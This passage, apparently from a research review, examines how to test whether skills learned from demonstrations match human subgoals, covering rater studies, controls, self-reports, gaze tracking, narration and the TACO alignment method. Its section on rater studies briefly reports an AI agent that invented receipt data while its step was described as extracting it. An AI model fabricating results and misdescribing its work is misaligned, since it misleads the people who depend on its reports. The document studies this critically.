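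A demonstrator might also slip, reaching for the milk's old place out of habit, finding juice in her hand and putting it back. Counting her first reach would give the wrong answer, because her correction is good evidence that she wanted milk. The experimenter should therefore record what she does once she has noticed the change.

Testing on new tasks works best for subgoals that the demonstrator could achieve in another way or find already achieved. It reveals little about whether she thinks of adding milk and sugar as one step or two.

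## Human ratings of how understandable learned skills are

A skill can help a robot learn without making sense to people watching. Researchers therefore often claim separately that the skills their methods learn are interpretable or meaningful, and they support this claim in four main ways.

| Design | What someone would do with the tea recording | What would count against the segments |
|---|---|---|
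| Inspecting a plot | The algorithm's developers colour the segments on a timeline and describe what they see | Very little, because they choose the description after seeing the plot |
| Scoring | A rater watches seconds 14–22 with the label "rinse the mug" and scores how coherent the clip is | A low score, though the label makes one less likely |
| Naming | A rater watches several clips from one cluster and writes a name for them | Raters write unrelated names, or can't think of one |
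| Predicting | A rater studies the segments and says what the woman will do next | Raters do no better than people who never saw the segments |

*Learning Robot Skills with Temporal Variational Inference* (2020) plots learned skills from several datasets on a map, with similar skills close together. For two sets of robot recordings, it reports that many skills matched traditional notions of skills in robotics. The map for another dataset was less clearly structured, but the paper still reports a diverse set of skills, including running, fencing and boxing. Inspecting a plot is a test that can hardly fail, because it is hard to say what map would have led to a different conclusion.

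Choices about what to display can also make skills look tidier. *Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2023) includes a map of four rooms, with coloured arrows showing which skill the agent used at each position and which way it usually moved. The map leaves out positions where the agent's actions varied a lot, so readers see the skills only where the behaviour was consistent.

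*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* reports that five skills appeared in all three training runs, which started from different random seeds. This repetition shows that the algorithm is fairly stable. But the researchers named the skills themselves by looking at the matching clips, and an outsider might have chosen different names.

Depending on the instructions annotators receive, their scores may not show whether a skill matches what a demonstrator intended. In *SkillCT* (2026), a benchmark for the written skills that AI agents use, annotators see a skill's declared objective and score how well the steps fit it. They also give lower scores to very narrow or very broad skills. That makes sense for reusable skills, but a demonstrator can have a narrow subgoal, such as checking that a spoon is clean.

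### Two claims of agreement with human concepts

Zhu and colleagues claim that the skills learned by their method, LOKI, align with human intuition. They base this on 71 demonstrations of three tasks in a simulated kitchen. Each task has four subtasks in a fixed order, such as opening the microwave, moving the kettle, switching on the light and opening a hinged cabinet.

The evidence for LOKI consists mainly of plots that its developers interpret themselves. Some show LOKI's boundaries over coloured bands marking the true subtasks. This is better than free description because a bad boundary would be visible. Another plot places every segment on a map and colours it by its true subtask. Segments from the same subtask were quite spread out, but the centres of the clusters were well separated.

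Zhu and colleagues also note that opening the microwave and opening the hinged cabinet are close together on this map. They take this as a sign that the map matches human knowledge, since both actions involve a rotating arm movement. People might well group the two actions for that reason, but someone who opens a microwave to heat soup has a different goal from someone who opens a cabinet to find a bowl.

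No outside rater looked at the segments. Zhu and colleagues also didn't compare them with a simple alternative, such as cutting each recording into four equal parts. Every recording of a task has the same subtasks in the same order, so the third quarter of one would often show much the same action as the third quarter of another. Equal parts might also form fairly tidy clusters. LOKI also forces all recordings of a task into one sequence of skills, so some of the consistency in its final segments comes from the method itself.

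Kim, Pinto and Kim (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Action Model*, make a similar claim about a model called HiLAM, which learns from videos without any record of the robot's actions. It first summarises the change between nearby frames as a list of numbers, called a latent action. It then starts a new segment at time $t$ if

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \hat q_{t-1} \cdot \hat k_t\right) \ge 0.5$$

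Here $\hat q_{t-1}$ and $\hat k_t$ are vectors of length 1 that the model computes from consecutive latent actions. Their dot product is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so a boundary falls wherever the product is zero or less. Another part of the training controls the average segment length.

Kim and colleagues say that the segments correspond to semantically meaningful skills. They illustrate this with a coloured timeline of a robot moving a bowl. The gripper moves towards the bowl in one segment, picks it up in the next, and carries it to the target and puts it down in the last.

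This description sounds natural, but the segments are uneven, with reaching and grasping separated and carrying and releasing combined. If HiLAM had joined the reach to the grasp, or split the carrying from the release, someone could have described the result just as easily. The paper criticises earlier methods for using fixed-length segments, but it doesn't show such segments on the same video for comparison, and it involved no raters.

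HiLAM produces segments at two levels, and Kim and colleagues use the coarser level by default because it gave the best results. After pretraining on human videos, the robot succeeded on 94% of long simulated tasks with the coarser segments and 89% with the finer ones. After pretraining on robot videos, it succeeded on 90% with either level. Success rates are a good basis for choosing a level for training a robot, but they don't show which level people would find more meaningful.

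Some claims of this kind would be easy to test with raters. Harvey and colleagues observed that their method put clips of the agent collecting wood from different directions into one cluster. Raters who hadn't seen the clusters could sort the same clips by what the agent was doing, and the researchers could compare the raters' groupings with the method's.

### What studies with raters found

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) divided recordings of computer work into segments and measured the segments' quality, although a language model did most of the rating. They collected 48 recordings of human professionals and 64 of AI agents doing 16 tasks, such as analysing data and designing a logo. Their system cut each recording where the screen changed sharply. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then merged segments that belonged together and wrote a subgoal for each step.

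The same model answered two yes-or-no questions about every step. It judged that the actions fitted the written subgoal in 92.8% of human steps and 95.6% of agent steps, averaged over recordings. It judged that the step was distinct from its neighbours in 83.8% of human steps and 98.1% of agent steps.

The question about fit was lenient. The model was instructed in the prompt to answer yes if the actions were an attempt to make progress, even if they hadn't achieved the subgoal, and also when there were no actions to judge.

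Wang and colleagues checked these answers by hand. Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two raters, was 0.637 for fit and 0.781 for distinctness. These figures compare the model with a human check, so they don't show how well two people would agree. The model may also have misjudged some of the rejected steps, which matter most. If the human check rejected as many steps as the model did, a kappa of 0.637 means they agreed on only about two thirds of the steps that each rejected for poor fit.

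One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows that a step's description can be clear but wrong. An agent couldn't read images of receipts, so it made up five entries and exported them to a spreadsheet. The step's description said the agent was writing a script to extract data from the receipts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in cases like this the steps often just restate the user's instruction.

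Asking people to predict what an agent can do tests their understanding, because their answers can be checked. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021), 108 online participants learned the rules of a game similar to Zelda. Half saw the agent's basic actions, and half saw higher-level capabilities that an algorithm had discovered. Both groups then answered five questions about what the agent could do, and the group that saw the capabilities was more accurate. However, the two groups chose from different sets of answers, so the capabilities group may have done better partly because its options were easier.

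*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) describes a smaller test. Participants saw the view from a self-driving car and a short logical description of what its controller had detected. They then chose between the controller's actual steering angle and one in the opposite direction. Random guesses would be right half the time, and someone who could see the road bend left might not need the description. Testing a second group with only the view of the road would show how much the description helped. The paper calls this experiment minimal and recommends more thorough ones.

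People may also find an explanation clear without being able to use it. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) separately measures how understandable people find explanations of a robot's behaviour and how accurately they infer that behaviour.

### Finding a purpose in any tidy segment

Even good ratings are weak evidence about intention because people readily see purposes in movement. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* describes a classic experiment in which viewers watched two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle. They described the shapes as shy, brave or aggressive, and told remarkably consistent stories about them. The shapes had no intentions, so agreement between viewers can't show that an intention exists.

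Ratings can separate movement that looks purposeful from movement that looks aimless. In *Effect of Intentional Bias on Agency Attribution of Animated Motion*, Osaka, Ikeda and Osaka (2012) asked 15 people to rate animated triangles from 1 (not at all intentional) to 7 (highly intentional). Animations in which the triangles seemed to chase or fight averaged 5.77, while matched animations in which they drifted averaged 1.79. But almost everything in a demonstration looks purposeful, including segments that an algorithm has cut in the wrong places.

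For example, someone could cut the tea recording every 15 seconds without watching it. Each piece would still be easy to name.

| Seconds | What the piece contains | A plausible name |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Filling the kettle and reaching for it again | "Get the water ready" |
| 15–30 | Most of the rinse, then the teabag | "Prepare the mug" |
| 30–45 | Filling the mug and starting to take out the teabag | "Brew the tea" |
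| 45–60 | Finishing with the teabag, adding milk and reaching for the sugar | "Add the milk" |
| 60–75 | Adding the sugar and stirring | "Sweeten the tea" |

A rater who saw these names would probably accept most of them, and the small mismatches at the edges would be easy to overlook.

A label can also change what people think they have seen. In *Intentionality Effects on Event Boundaries*, participants read that a woman wanted an orange either to eat with breakfast or to use as a garnish. They then saw a picture of the result, such as a partly peeled orange, and answered whether she had peeled it. They were more likely to say yes to a partly finished result if it satisfied her goal. Similarly, raters watching the same action may see a thorough wash if the label is "clean the mug" but a quick swirl if it is "warm the mug".

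### Controls that would make ratings more informative

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used controls that studies of learned skills could copy. They asked whether individual neurons in BERT, a language model, stood for recognisable concepts. For each neuron, they took the ten sentences that activated it most and looked for something the sentences had in common.

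They did the same for random combinations of neurons and for sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators examined each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Most activating for a random combination | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chosen at random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

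The random sentences show that the annotators were not imagining patterns everywhere. But patterns were as common for random combinations as for neurons, so finding a pattern for a neuron was no evidence that the neuron was a special unit. Without the random combinations, 80% would have looked like strong support for that idea. Relying on one rater is also risky, since a single annotator would have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets.

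The patterns that neurons seemed to respond to changed with the dataset. One neuron seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset and to historical events in another. Similarly, a cluster of clips from the tea maker's kitchen might look like "rinse the mug", but recordings of people draining pasta might show that it groups any tipping movement over a sink.

A study of learned skills should mix the algorithm's segments with two other kinds: segments with random start and end times, and an equal number of evenly spaced segments. If the learned segments average 6 out of 7 and the evenly spaced ones average 5.8, the ratings are only weak evidence in favour of the algorithm. Random segments alone would be too easy to beat, because many would begin or end halfway through a movement.

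Researchers should also withhold the labels at first. Raters could write their own names for the clips, and a second group could match those names to the clips. With eight clips and eight names, random guessing would get one match right on average. To test whether raters can identify a purpose, researchers could show half the raters the rinse labelled "clean the mug" and the other half the same clip labelled "warm the mug". If both groups give high scores, researchers can't tell from those scores which purpose the woman had.

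None of these controls provides information about what the demonstrator intended. For that, the raters need to include the demonstrators, and the demonstrators should name the segments before they see anyone else's labels. A demonstrator's account can also be wrong, but its mistakes are less likely to match an outside rater's.

### Why understandable skills still matter

Someone supervising a robot needs subtasks she can understand, wherever they came from. If a tea-making robot has learned a step called "rinse the mug", its owner can tell it to skip that step without knowing whether the demonstrator rinsed from habit. If the robot has instead learned a skill that covers the end of rinsing and the start of adding the teabag, the owner can't easily remove one without the other.

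People also seem to think about robots at this level. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (2024) argues that people usually predict whether an autonomous car will pass or merge rather than its exact speed. Its tests, including a study with real human predictions, suggest that a model based on these broad patterns estimates people's expectations better than more precise models do.

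Understandable steps can also help people share work with a machine. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an AI agent got stuck because it couldn't navigate a set of files. A person found the files, and the agent then completed the analysis. Together they finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone. They could split the work this way because finding the files was a recognisable step that a person could take over.

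Ratings such as those in *SkillComposer* (2026) are sensible for this purpose. The study's 12 participants used two systems for programming a robot in ordinary language, and rated how predictable the output was and how well the robot's skills fitted the task. A supervisor also needs to notice when a description is false, as with the invented receipt data. Researchers could test this by mixing false descriptions in with true ones and counting how many the raters catch.

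## What demonstrators report and reveal about their own subgoals

The simplest way to learn the tea maker's subgoals is to ask her. Her answer would be more direct evidence of her intentions than any rating or success rate, but it could be wrong, and it would depend on the timing and wording of the question. Some of the best tests of such answers use small invented maps, because researchers can compare what people say with the routes they take.

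### Where people say they would aim

People sometimes choose a place as a subgoal even though they don't want to go there for its own sake. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone planning a trip from work to the post office. She rarely makes that trip, but she knows how to reach a café on the way and can easily work out the rest from there. She therefore heads for the café first, even if she doesn't want a coffee. An observer who saw her walk past it would probably not guess that it was part of her plan.

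To learn which places people choose as subgoals, Correa and colleagues gave each participant a map of eight connected locations. Of the 11,117 possible maps of that size, 1,676 had enough long trips for the experiment, and the researchers drew 30 of these at random. They arranged the locations in a circle in random order so that distance on the screen was uninformative. During a trip, they showed only the connections from the current location. Participants made 30 trips of at least two moves, alternating with single-move trips that evened out how often they visited each location.

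Participants then planned ten trips and, for each, picked a location they would visit along the way. Next, they went through the same trips and said which location they would set as a subgoal, or clicked on the destination if they wouldn't set one. In the preprint, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) explain that they asked the indirect question first to avoid biasing the answers. Finally, participants chose one location for instant teleportation. The researchers excluded anyone whose routes were too inefficient, which left 806 of the 952 people who finished.

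When the researchers averaged over everyone who had learned the same map, answers to the first two questions had a correlation of 0.98. But one person's choices of subgoal correlated with the group's at 0.71 on average, so a theory that predicts the group's answers well may still be wrong about a particular demonstrator.

### Short descriptions and cheap plans

*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) links people's subgoals to compression. It proposes that the best hierarchy gives the shortest description of the best solutions to all the tasks a person might face. LOVE later used a similar idea, but it compresses the recordings it receives, not the best solutions to a whole set of tasks.

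Solway and colleagues divide a map into regions and allow a skill for each way out of a region. The length of the description, in nats, is then

$$L = \sum_i \big[a_i \ln(d_i + k_i) + b_i \ln d_i\big]$$

At step $i$, the traveller can choose among $d_i$ moves and $k_i$ skills. The value of $a_i$ is 1 if the step fixes a new choice in the plan for that trip, and $b_i$ is 1 if it fixes a new choice inside a skill. Each is 0 otherwise. The description specifies the steps inside a skill only once, so later trips can reuse them without adding to its length.

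Suppose a walk to a doorway takes four steps, with three possible moves at each. Without skills, describing the walk takes $4 \ln 3 = 4.4$ nats on every trip. If the traveller has a skill for this walk and one other skill, describing the walk takes 4.4 nats once, plus $\ln 5 = 1.6$ nats on each trip to pick the skill from the three moves and two skills. Each skill also lengthens the description of other choices in the plan, because it adds an option to them. The theory therefore favours doorways and other bottlenecks, which many trips share.

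People also seem to favour bottlenecks. Solway and colleagues taught 40 people the layout of a ten-location town by drilling them on which locations were neighbours, without showing them a map. They then asked each person where to put a bus stop that would be reachable from anywhere in town. After adjusting for chance, people made one of the two bottleneck locations their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other locations. In another experiment, 35 people solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles. When a puzzle had two equally short solutions, 17 people usually took the one that crossed fewer of the theory's region boundaries, and 7 usually took the other.

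These results show that people notice bottlenecks, but they don't show that people look for the shortest description, because most theories predict much the same subgoals on maps with an obvious bottleneck. Correa and colleagues used randomly drawn maps to distinguish between the theories.

Their own theory is that people choose subgoals that make planning cheaper. The value of heading from $s$ to subgoal $z$ is

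$$R(s,z) = \sum_{\pi,t} P(\pi,t \mid s,z)\,\big[-|\pi| - t\big]$$

where $|\pi|$ is the length of the route, $t$ is the time it takes to find it, and $P$ is the probability that the person's method of searching produces that route in that time. The best subgoals give the highest total value, averaged over all the trips the person might have to make.

A planner who considers three moves at each step of a six-step trip has $3^6 = 729$ sequences to check. If she already has a suitable subgoal halfway, she can plan two three-step trips instead, with $2 \times 27 = 54$ sequences to check. The saving depends on how she searches. Correa and colleagues found that a midpoint subgoal helped two systematic search methods but made random wandering less efficient.

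*Betweenness centrality* is a simpler way to predict subgoals. It measures how often a location lies on shortest routes, averaged over all starting points and destinations. For example, suppose a corridor joins two groups of three rooms. Within each group, every room has a door to the other two, and one room also opens onto the corridor. The corridor has two doors, and the rooms next to it have three. But the corridor lies on the shortest route between 9 of the 15 pairs of other places, compared with 8 of 15 for each adjoining room and none for the other rooms. Betweenness therefore predicts that the corridor is the subgoal, while counting doors predicts the rooms beside it.

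Correa and colleagues also tested the theory, from *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, that people infer regions with many connections inside them and few between them. The table gives likelihood-ratio statistics for how much better each account predicted participants' answers than random choice did, with higher values being better.

| Account | "Subgoal" question | "Along the way" question | Teleportation question |
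|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, trying short routes before longer ones | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, spreading outwards from the start | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Shortest description | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Inferred regions | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often the participant had visited each location | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Number of connections | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
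| Planning cost, random wandering | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Shortest description did far better than chance but worse than betweenness on every question. Part of the gap may come from how Correa and colleagues tested it. The theory produces regions rather than subgoals, so they converted regions into subgoals by giving equal weight to every location on a region's boundary. The planning theory ranges from second place to last place depending on how people search, which the experiment could not observe.

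Correa and colleagues suggest that betweenness did best because people use something like it as a shortcut to plans that need little computation. On the 11,117 maps, its predictions closely matched those of the planning theory in the second row, and it is much easier to compute. But people probably don't calculate it exactly, since that would require finding the shortest routes between all pairs of locations. They might instead remember which places they visit most, but that explanation fitted the answers less well.

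The preference could also be a by-product of learning. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained neural networks to find shortest routes on the same 30 maps. When several routes were equally short, the trained networks tended to choose those through locations with high betweenness, although the training examples had favoured none of them. The effect was small but consistent, and it did not appear in networks trained on random routes. The networks were not given subgoals or required to choose any. A demonstrator who tends to pass through central places may therefore have learned good routes without aiming for those places.

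The comparison is mildly discouraging for algorithms that look for the shortest description. Their assumption about people is roughly right, and where there is a clear bottleneck, they should often find the subgoal people would name. Elsewhere, people seem to prefer places that are useful for many trips, including trips that may not be in the algorithm's recordings. The implications for the tea recording are less clear, because the participants were planning routes on an unfamiliar map, while the tea maker follows a routine she hardly needs to plan.

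### Whether people go where they say

Correa and colleagues also checked whether participants had travelled through the locations they later named as subgoals. They used trips on which the participant had taken a shortest route and could have taken another of the same length. Participants had passed through the location they named 75.4% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had chosen among the shortest routes at random.

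The difference is statistically reliable but small. We would see the same difference if participants had steered by the named location on about one trip in six and chosen a route at random on the rest. The high baseline also limits how much an observer can learn from a route. If 70.5% of the shortest routes pass through a location, seeing someone take one of them favours the hypothesis that the location was her subgoal by a likelihood ratio of at most 1.4. An observer may therefore learn something from the subgoal she reports that her route does not show, but the route is only weak evidence that her report is correct.

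The true link may be stronger than these figures suggest. Participants named their subgoals minutes after the trips, and they were still learning the map while they travelled. The researchers separated the two stages because asking people to name a subgoal might lead them to go there. Participants were also slower to respond at the locations they later named, perhaps because they paused there to plan the next stretch, but Correa and colleagues did not design the experiment to measure response times.

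A message during the trips also told participants that setting subgoals might help. The study is therefore better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they would use any unprompted.

### What people can say about their own thinking

People can name a location more easily than they can explain a habit. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Ericsson and Simon argue that inaccurate reports arise when researchers ask a person about something she never paid attention to, so she has to infer an answer instead of remembering one. On this view, thinking aloud is largely trustworthy because people only have to say what is already on their minds. In a later article, Ericsson and Simon review evidence that people can sometimes think aloud without changing the course of their thoughts.

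*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) compared reports people gave while making a decision with those they gave afterwards. Reports given during the decision contained more separate statements and revealed more about the steps that led to the choice. This supports asking demonstrators about their subgoals during the task, although a longer report is not necessarily more accurate.

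The best-known case against trusting people's explanations is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers examined four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone said no when asked whether it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that they give reasons that merely seem plausible.

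Critics have disputed how much this shows. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain their data. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use the stocking experiment to discredit introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it may be the most cited article in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme had continued its work.

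The two sides are easier to reconcile than they appear. The shoppers could presumably say which stockings they had picked and what they had noticed about them, but they were wrong about a cause they had not noticed. The tea maker could make a similar mistake. Her mid-swirl answer, "rinsing the mug", would be reliable, but if someone asked her an hour later why she had done it, she might say "to get the dust out", because that was once her reason.

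Asking for reasons during the task causes a different problem, because it can change how people do the task. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which thinking aloud alone did not change performance on average, but requests for further information, such as explanations, improved it. The paper adds that the effects of thinking aloud may depend on the task. A tea maker who had to justify each step might realise that the rinse was pointless and leave it out, so the recording would no longer show her usual routine.

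Researchers still tend to prefer reports given during the task. *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations*, a 2026 comparison of experts and novices, used them because people who report afterwards rely on memory and may add, remove or alter steps. For demonstrators, reports given during the task and reports given afterwards are useful for different questions.

| When to ask | What to ask the tea maker | Main risk |
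|---|---|---|
| Before she starts | "What are you going to do?" | She makes a more detailed plan than usual, or follows it because she has stated it |
| While she works | "Say whatever is on your mind" | She doesn't mention steps that need no attention |
| Straight afterwards, with the video | "Where did you move on to something else?" | She divides up what she sees in the video, not what she had in mind |
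| Much later | "Why did you rinse the mug?" | She gives a plausible reason that was not hers at the time |

A demonstrator who doesn't mention a step while thinking aloud may still have done it intentionally. She might pour the milk without comment because she has done it so often. An early question can also lead her to describe her actions in a way she otherwise wouldn't have, just as the students with awkward coffee cups adopted the description in their questionnaire. A neutral instruction to think aloud is therefore safer than asking, "Are you cleaning the mug now?"

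### Following the operator's eyes

Eye movements can show what a demonstrator is attending to without her having to speak. When people handle objects, they usually look at the one they need next, then shift their gaze to another. *Gaze-Guided Task Decomposition for Imitation Learning in Robotic Manipulation* (Takizawa, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2025) used this pattern to divide recordings of a two-armed robot, which a person controlled while watching through an eye-tracking headset.

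The method first smooths the gaze data over two seconds, which removes brief glances. It places a boundary where the gaze jump and the change in the image around the gaze point both exceed set thresholds. It then finds the most common number of boundaries for the task. If a recording has more or fewer, the method raises or lowers both thresholds for that recording in 1% steps until the number matches.

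Takizawa and colleagues counted the recordings whose segments differed from the majority's in number or timing.

| Task | Recordings | Differed with fixed thresholds | Differed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap a candy in a handkerchief | 64 | 1 | 0 |
| Move a flask on a stand | 106 | 7 | 1 |
| Hold a bottle and remove its cap | 110 | 39 | 0 |
| All | 280 | 47 | 1 |

The last column overstates the agreement between recordings, because the adjustment is designed to give every recording the same number of segments. The fixed thresholds are a fairer test, and with them 83% of the recordings agreed with the majority. Most of the exceptions came from the bottle task, where the operator's gaze changed less between the bottle and its cap.

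The segments seem sensible. In the candy task, the operator picks up the candy, places it on the handkerchief, grasps a corner and folds it over. A grasping segment ended only after the object had risen slightly and the operator could see that the grasp had worked. A rule based on the gripper would have placed the boundary earlier, when the gripper closed. If the subgoal was to get hold of the candy, the later boundary is probably closer to when the operator achieved it.

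However, Takizawa and colleagues checked the segments only against the majority and their own intuition, not against subgoals that operators had stated. One author apparently operated the robot in two of the three tasks, so that intuition may partly reflect a demonstrator's view, but this demonstrator already knew the hypothesis.

The one remaining exception shows why agreement with the majority is a poor standard for intention. In that recording, the operator looked at the flask's destination before grasping the flask. Takizawa and colleagues count the resulting segmentation as incorrect, which makes sense if the aim is consistent training data. But the early glance may have accurately shown that the operator was already thinking about where to put it. Gaze can reveal a plan before the hand starts to carry it out, so a gaze shift may not mark when one subgoal ends and the next begins.

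Observers can also learn little about purpose from gaze. The tea maker would look at the mug whether she was rinsing it to clean it, to warm it or from habit. If she first stirred to dissolve the sugar and then to cool the tea, her eyes might stay on the same spot throughout. *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* describes a similar problem with reading, where a series of fixations might mean that the reader is summarising or comparing, and researchers need other information to tell which.

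Like Zhu and colleagues' realignment, the adjustment can also erase real differences between demonstrators. Takizawa and colleagues acknowledge that one person may grasp a cup before pouring water into it, while another pours without touching the cup.

### Recording the subgoals first

The most convincing test would establish the demonstrator's subgoals before she begins, record her performance, and give the recording to an algorithm that has no access to those subgoals. Jiang and colleagues' test of LOVE came close because they assigned the lists of objects in advance, but their demonstrator was a program.

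Researchers can also get people to record how they divide a task before it is carried out. In the Lightbot study, *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction*, participants write programs that make a robot switch on all the lights in a small world of blocks. The sub-processes in a program record how the person grouped the moves, and running the program produces behaviour that an algorithm could try to decompose. But players are asked to write efficient programs, which would favour an algorithm based on compression. People may also organise a task differently when they write instructions for a robot than when they do it themselves.

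For a physical task such as making tea, the experimenter could either assign subgoals or ask for them. Assigning them gives more control. Half the demonstrators could rinse the mug to warm it and half to clean it, and an algorithm meant to recover purposes should tell the two groups apart. But a demonstrator might do as she was told while also pursuing aims of her own. Asking each demonstrator to write down her own plan avoids this, but writing it might change what she does. To check, the experimenter could have other demonstrators make tea without writing anything and compare their behavior with that of the people who wrote plans.

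The plans would also need a fair comparison, because almost everyone's plan for tea includes hot water and a teabag, and an algorithm could match most of any plan by listing the usual steps. One solution is to show a judge the algorithm's decomposition of a recording and two plans, one from that demonstrator and one from someone else who performed the same steps but grouped them differently or had different reasons, and ask which plan is the demonstrator's. With 20 recordings, a judge who guessed would pick the right plan 10 times on average, and would have only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right.

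Even a written plan wouldn't settle every case. If the tea maker rinsed the mug but her plan didn't mention it, she might have rinsed it from habit or thought the step too obvious to write down. Giving her a mug straight from a hot dishwasher could help tell these apart, and repeating the test with many people would give a rough estimate of how often a repeated step is only a habit.

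## Narration and instructions as supervision

Suppose the tea maker says "I'll just warm the mug" as she pours in the first hot water. Her words reveal her purpose, which the recording alone doesn't, because her movements would look the same if she were washing off dust or rinsing from habit. Language can also narrow down the ways to divide a task into steps. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that anything from one long skill to hundreds of single-step ones can reproduce a recording perfectly. Someone who says "add milk, add sugar, then stir" fixes the number of steps and their order, which rules out almost all of those divisions.

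Whether the words also convey what the demonstrator intended depends on who is speaking, when, and what the speaker knows.

### Who speaks, and when

| Speaker | When | What the speaker might say about seconds 14–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants tea | Before the task | Nothing, because "Tea with milk and one sugar, please" doesn't mention the mug |
| The demonstrator | During the task | "I'll just get the mug ready" |
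| The demonstrator | Afterwards, watching the video | "Rinse the mug" |
| Another viewer | Afterwards | "She swirls water in the mug and tips it out" |

Instructions often describe a whole task in one sentence. Chiu and Chu (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition*, note that existing methods typically attach this sentence to the entire demonstration. Filling the kettle and stirring would then both be labeled "make a cup of tea", which makes it hard to learn what each stage requires.

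Narration during a task can be more detailed, but speakers also talk about other things. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) describes the speech in HowTo100M, a large collection of online videos, as noisy and only sometimes about the activity taking place.

The 32 participants in EPIC-KITCHENS filmed themselves whenever they entered their own kitchens. After finishing all the recordings, each participant watched the videos and described the actions aloud, in English if fluent enough and otherwise in their native language (Damen et al., 2018, *Scaling Egocentric Vision*). Crowd workers then produced the reference labels from these narrations.

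*The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (2020) describes participants' narration of their own actions as "reflecting true intention". The claim has some merit because a participant who opened a cupboard to get salt may remember wanting the salt, while a stranger sees only the cupboard opening. But the researchers asked participants what they did, not why, so a narration such as "rinse the mug" would leave the purpose unstated. *HD-EPIC* (2025), a later kitchen dataset, comes closer to recording intentions because participants also said how and why they did something when this was relevant.

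Ego4D has 3,670 hours of video recorded by 931 people wearing cameras and described by other people. Two annotators independently watched each five-minute clip, summarised it, then watched it again, pausing to write a sentence about each thing the wearer did. The annotation instructions for a related dataset, *Ego-Exo4D* (2023), call for one verb per sentence where possible and one timestamp, within about a second of the event.

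The grammar of a label doesn't always show who wrote it. *Localizing Active Objects from Egocentric Vision with Symbolic World Knowledge* (2023) uses EPIC-KITCHENS narrations unchanged as instructions, because they already read like commands. It also uses a fixed rule to convert Ego4D descriptions such as "C cuts the vegetables with the knife" into commands. A line such as "rinse the mug" in a training set could therefore be a request the demonstrator heard, her own later description, or a stranger's description.

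### How TACO fits a list to a recording

Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2018) developed *TACO* (temporal alignment for control), a method that needs only an ordered list of subtasks for each recording, without any times. They call this list a *task sketch*. TACO learns one policy for each kind of subtask, and each policy can also select a stop action.

This small example uses the list "add milk, add sugar, stir" and five snapshots from the last 25 seconds of the tea recording, at 52, 57, 62, 67 and 72 seconds. The steps must follow the listed order and each needs at least one snapshot, so there are six ways to align them with the snapshots.

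Suppose, partway through training, each policy gives probability 0.8 to what the woman does during its own step and 0.1 to what she does during another step. Suppose also that stopping is always as likely as continuing. This affects all six alignments equally, so we can leave it out of the comparison.

| Snapshots for milk, sugar and stirring | Probability of her actions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
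| 2, 1, 2 (correct) | 0.328 | 77% |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0.041 | 10% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.041 | 10% |
| 1, 1, 3 | 0.005 | 1% |
| 1, 3, 1 | 0.005 | 1% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.005 | 1% |

TACO adds up all six alignments and adjusts the policies to raise the total, so each alignment affects the policies in proportion to its share. A simpler method would keep only the best alignment. The snapshot at 57 seconds, when she is still dealing with the milk, belongs to the milk step in alignments that make up 88% of the total, so with TACO it mostly trains the milk policy but also slightly trains the sugar policy.

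Before training, the policies don't favor any of the six alignments, so all six are equally probable. The milk step still includes the first snapshot in all six, the second in three and the third in only one, so the milk policy learns mostly from the start of the clip. As it gets better at predicting how she pours milk, alignments that assign the pouring to another step become less probable. Recordings with the same steps in different positions help separate the policies further.

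Listing every alignment soon becomes impossible. With eight steps and 2,250 frames, the full tea recording has about 57 billion billion. TACO gets the same total by working through the recording one frame at a time:

$$\alpha_t(l) = \pi_l(a_t \mid s_t)\big[\alpha_{t-1}(l-1)\,\pi_{l-1}(\text{stop} \mid s_t) + \alpha_{t-1}(l)\,(1-\pi_l(\text{stop} \mid s_t))\big]$$

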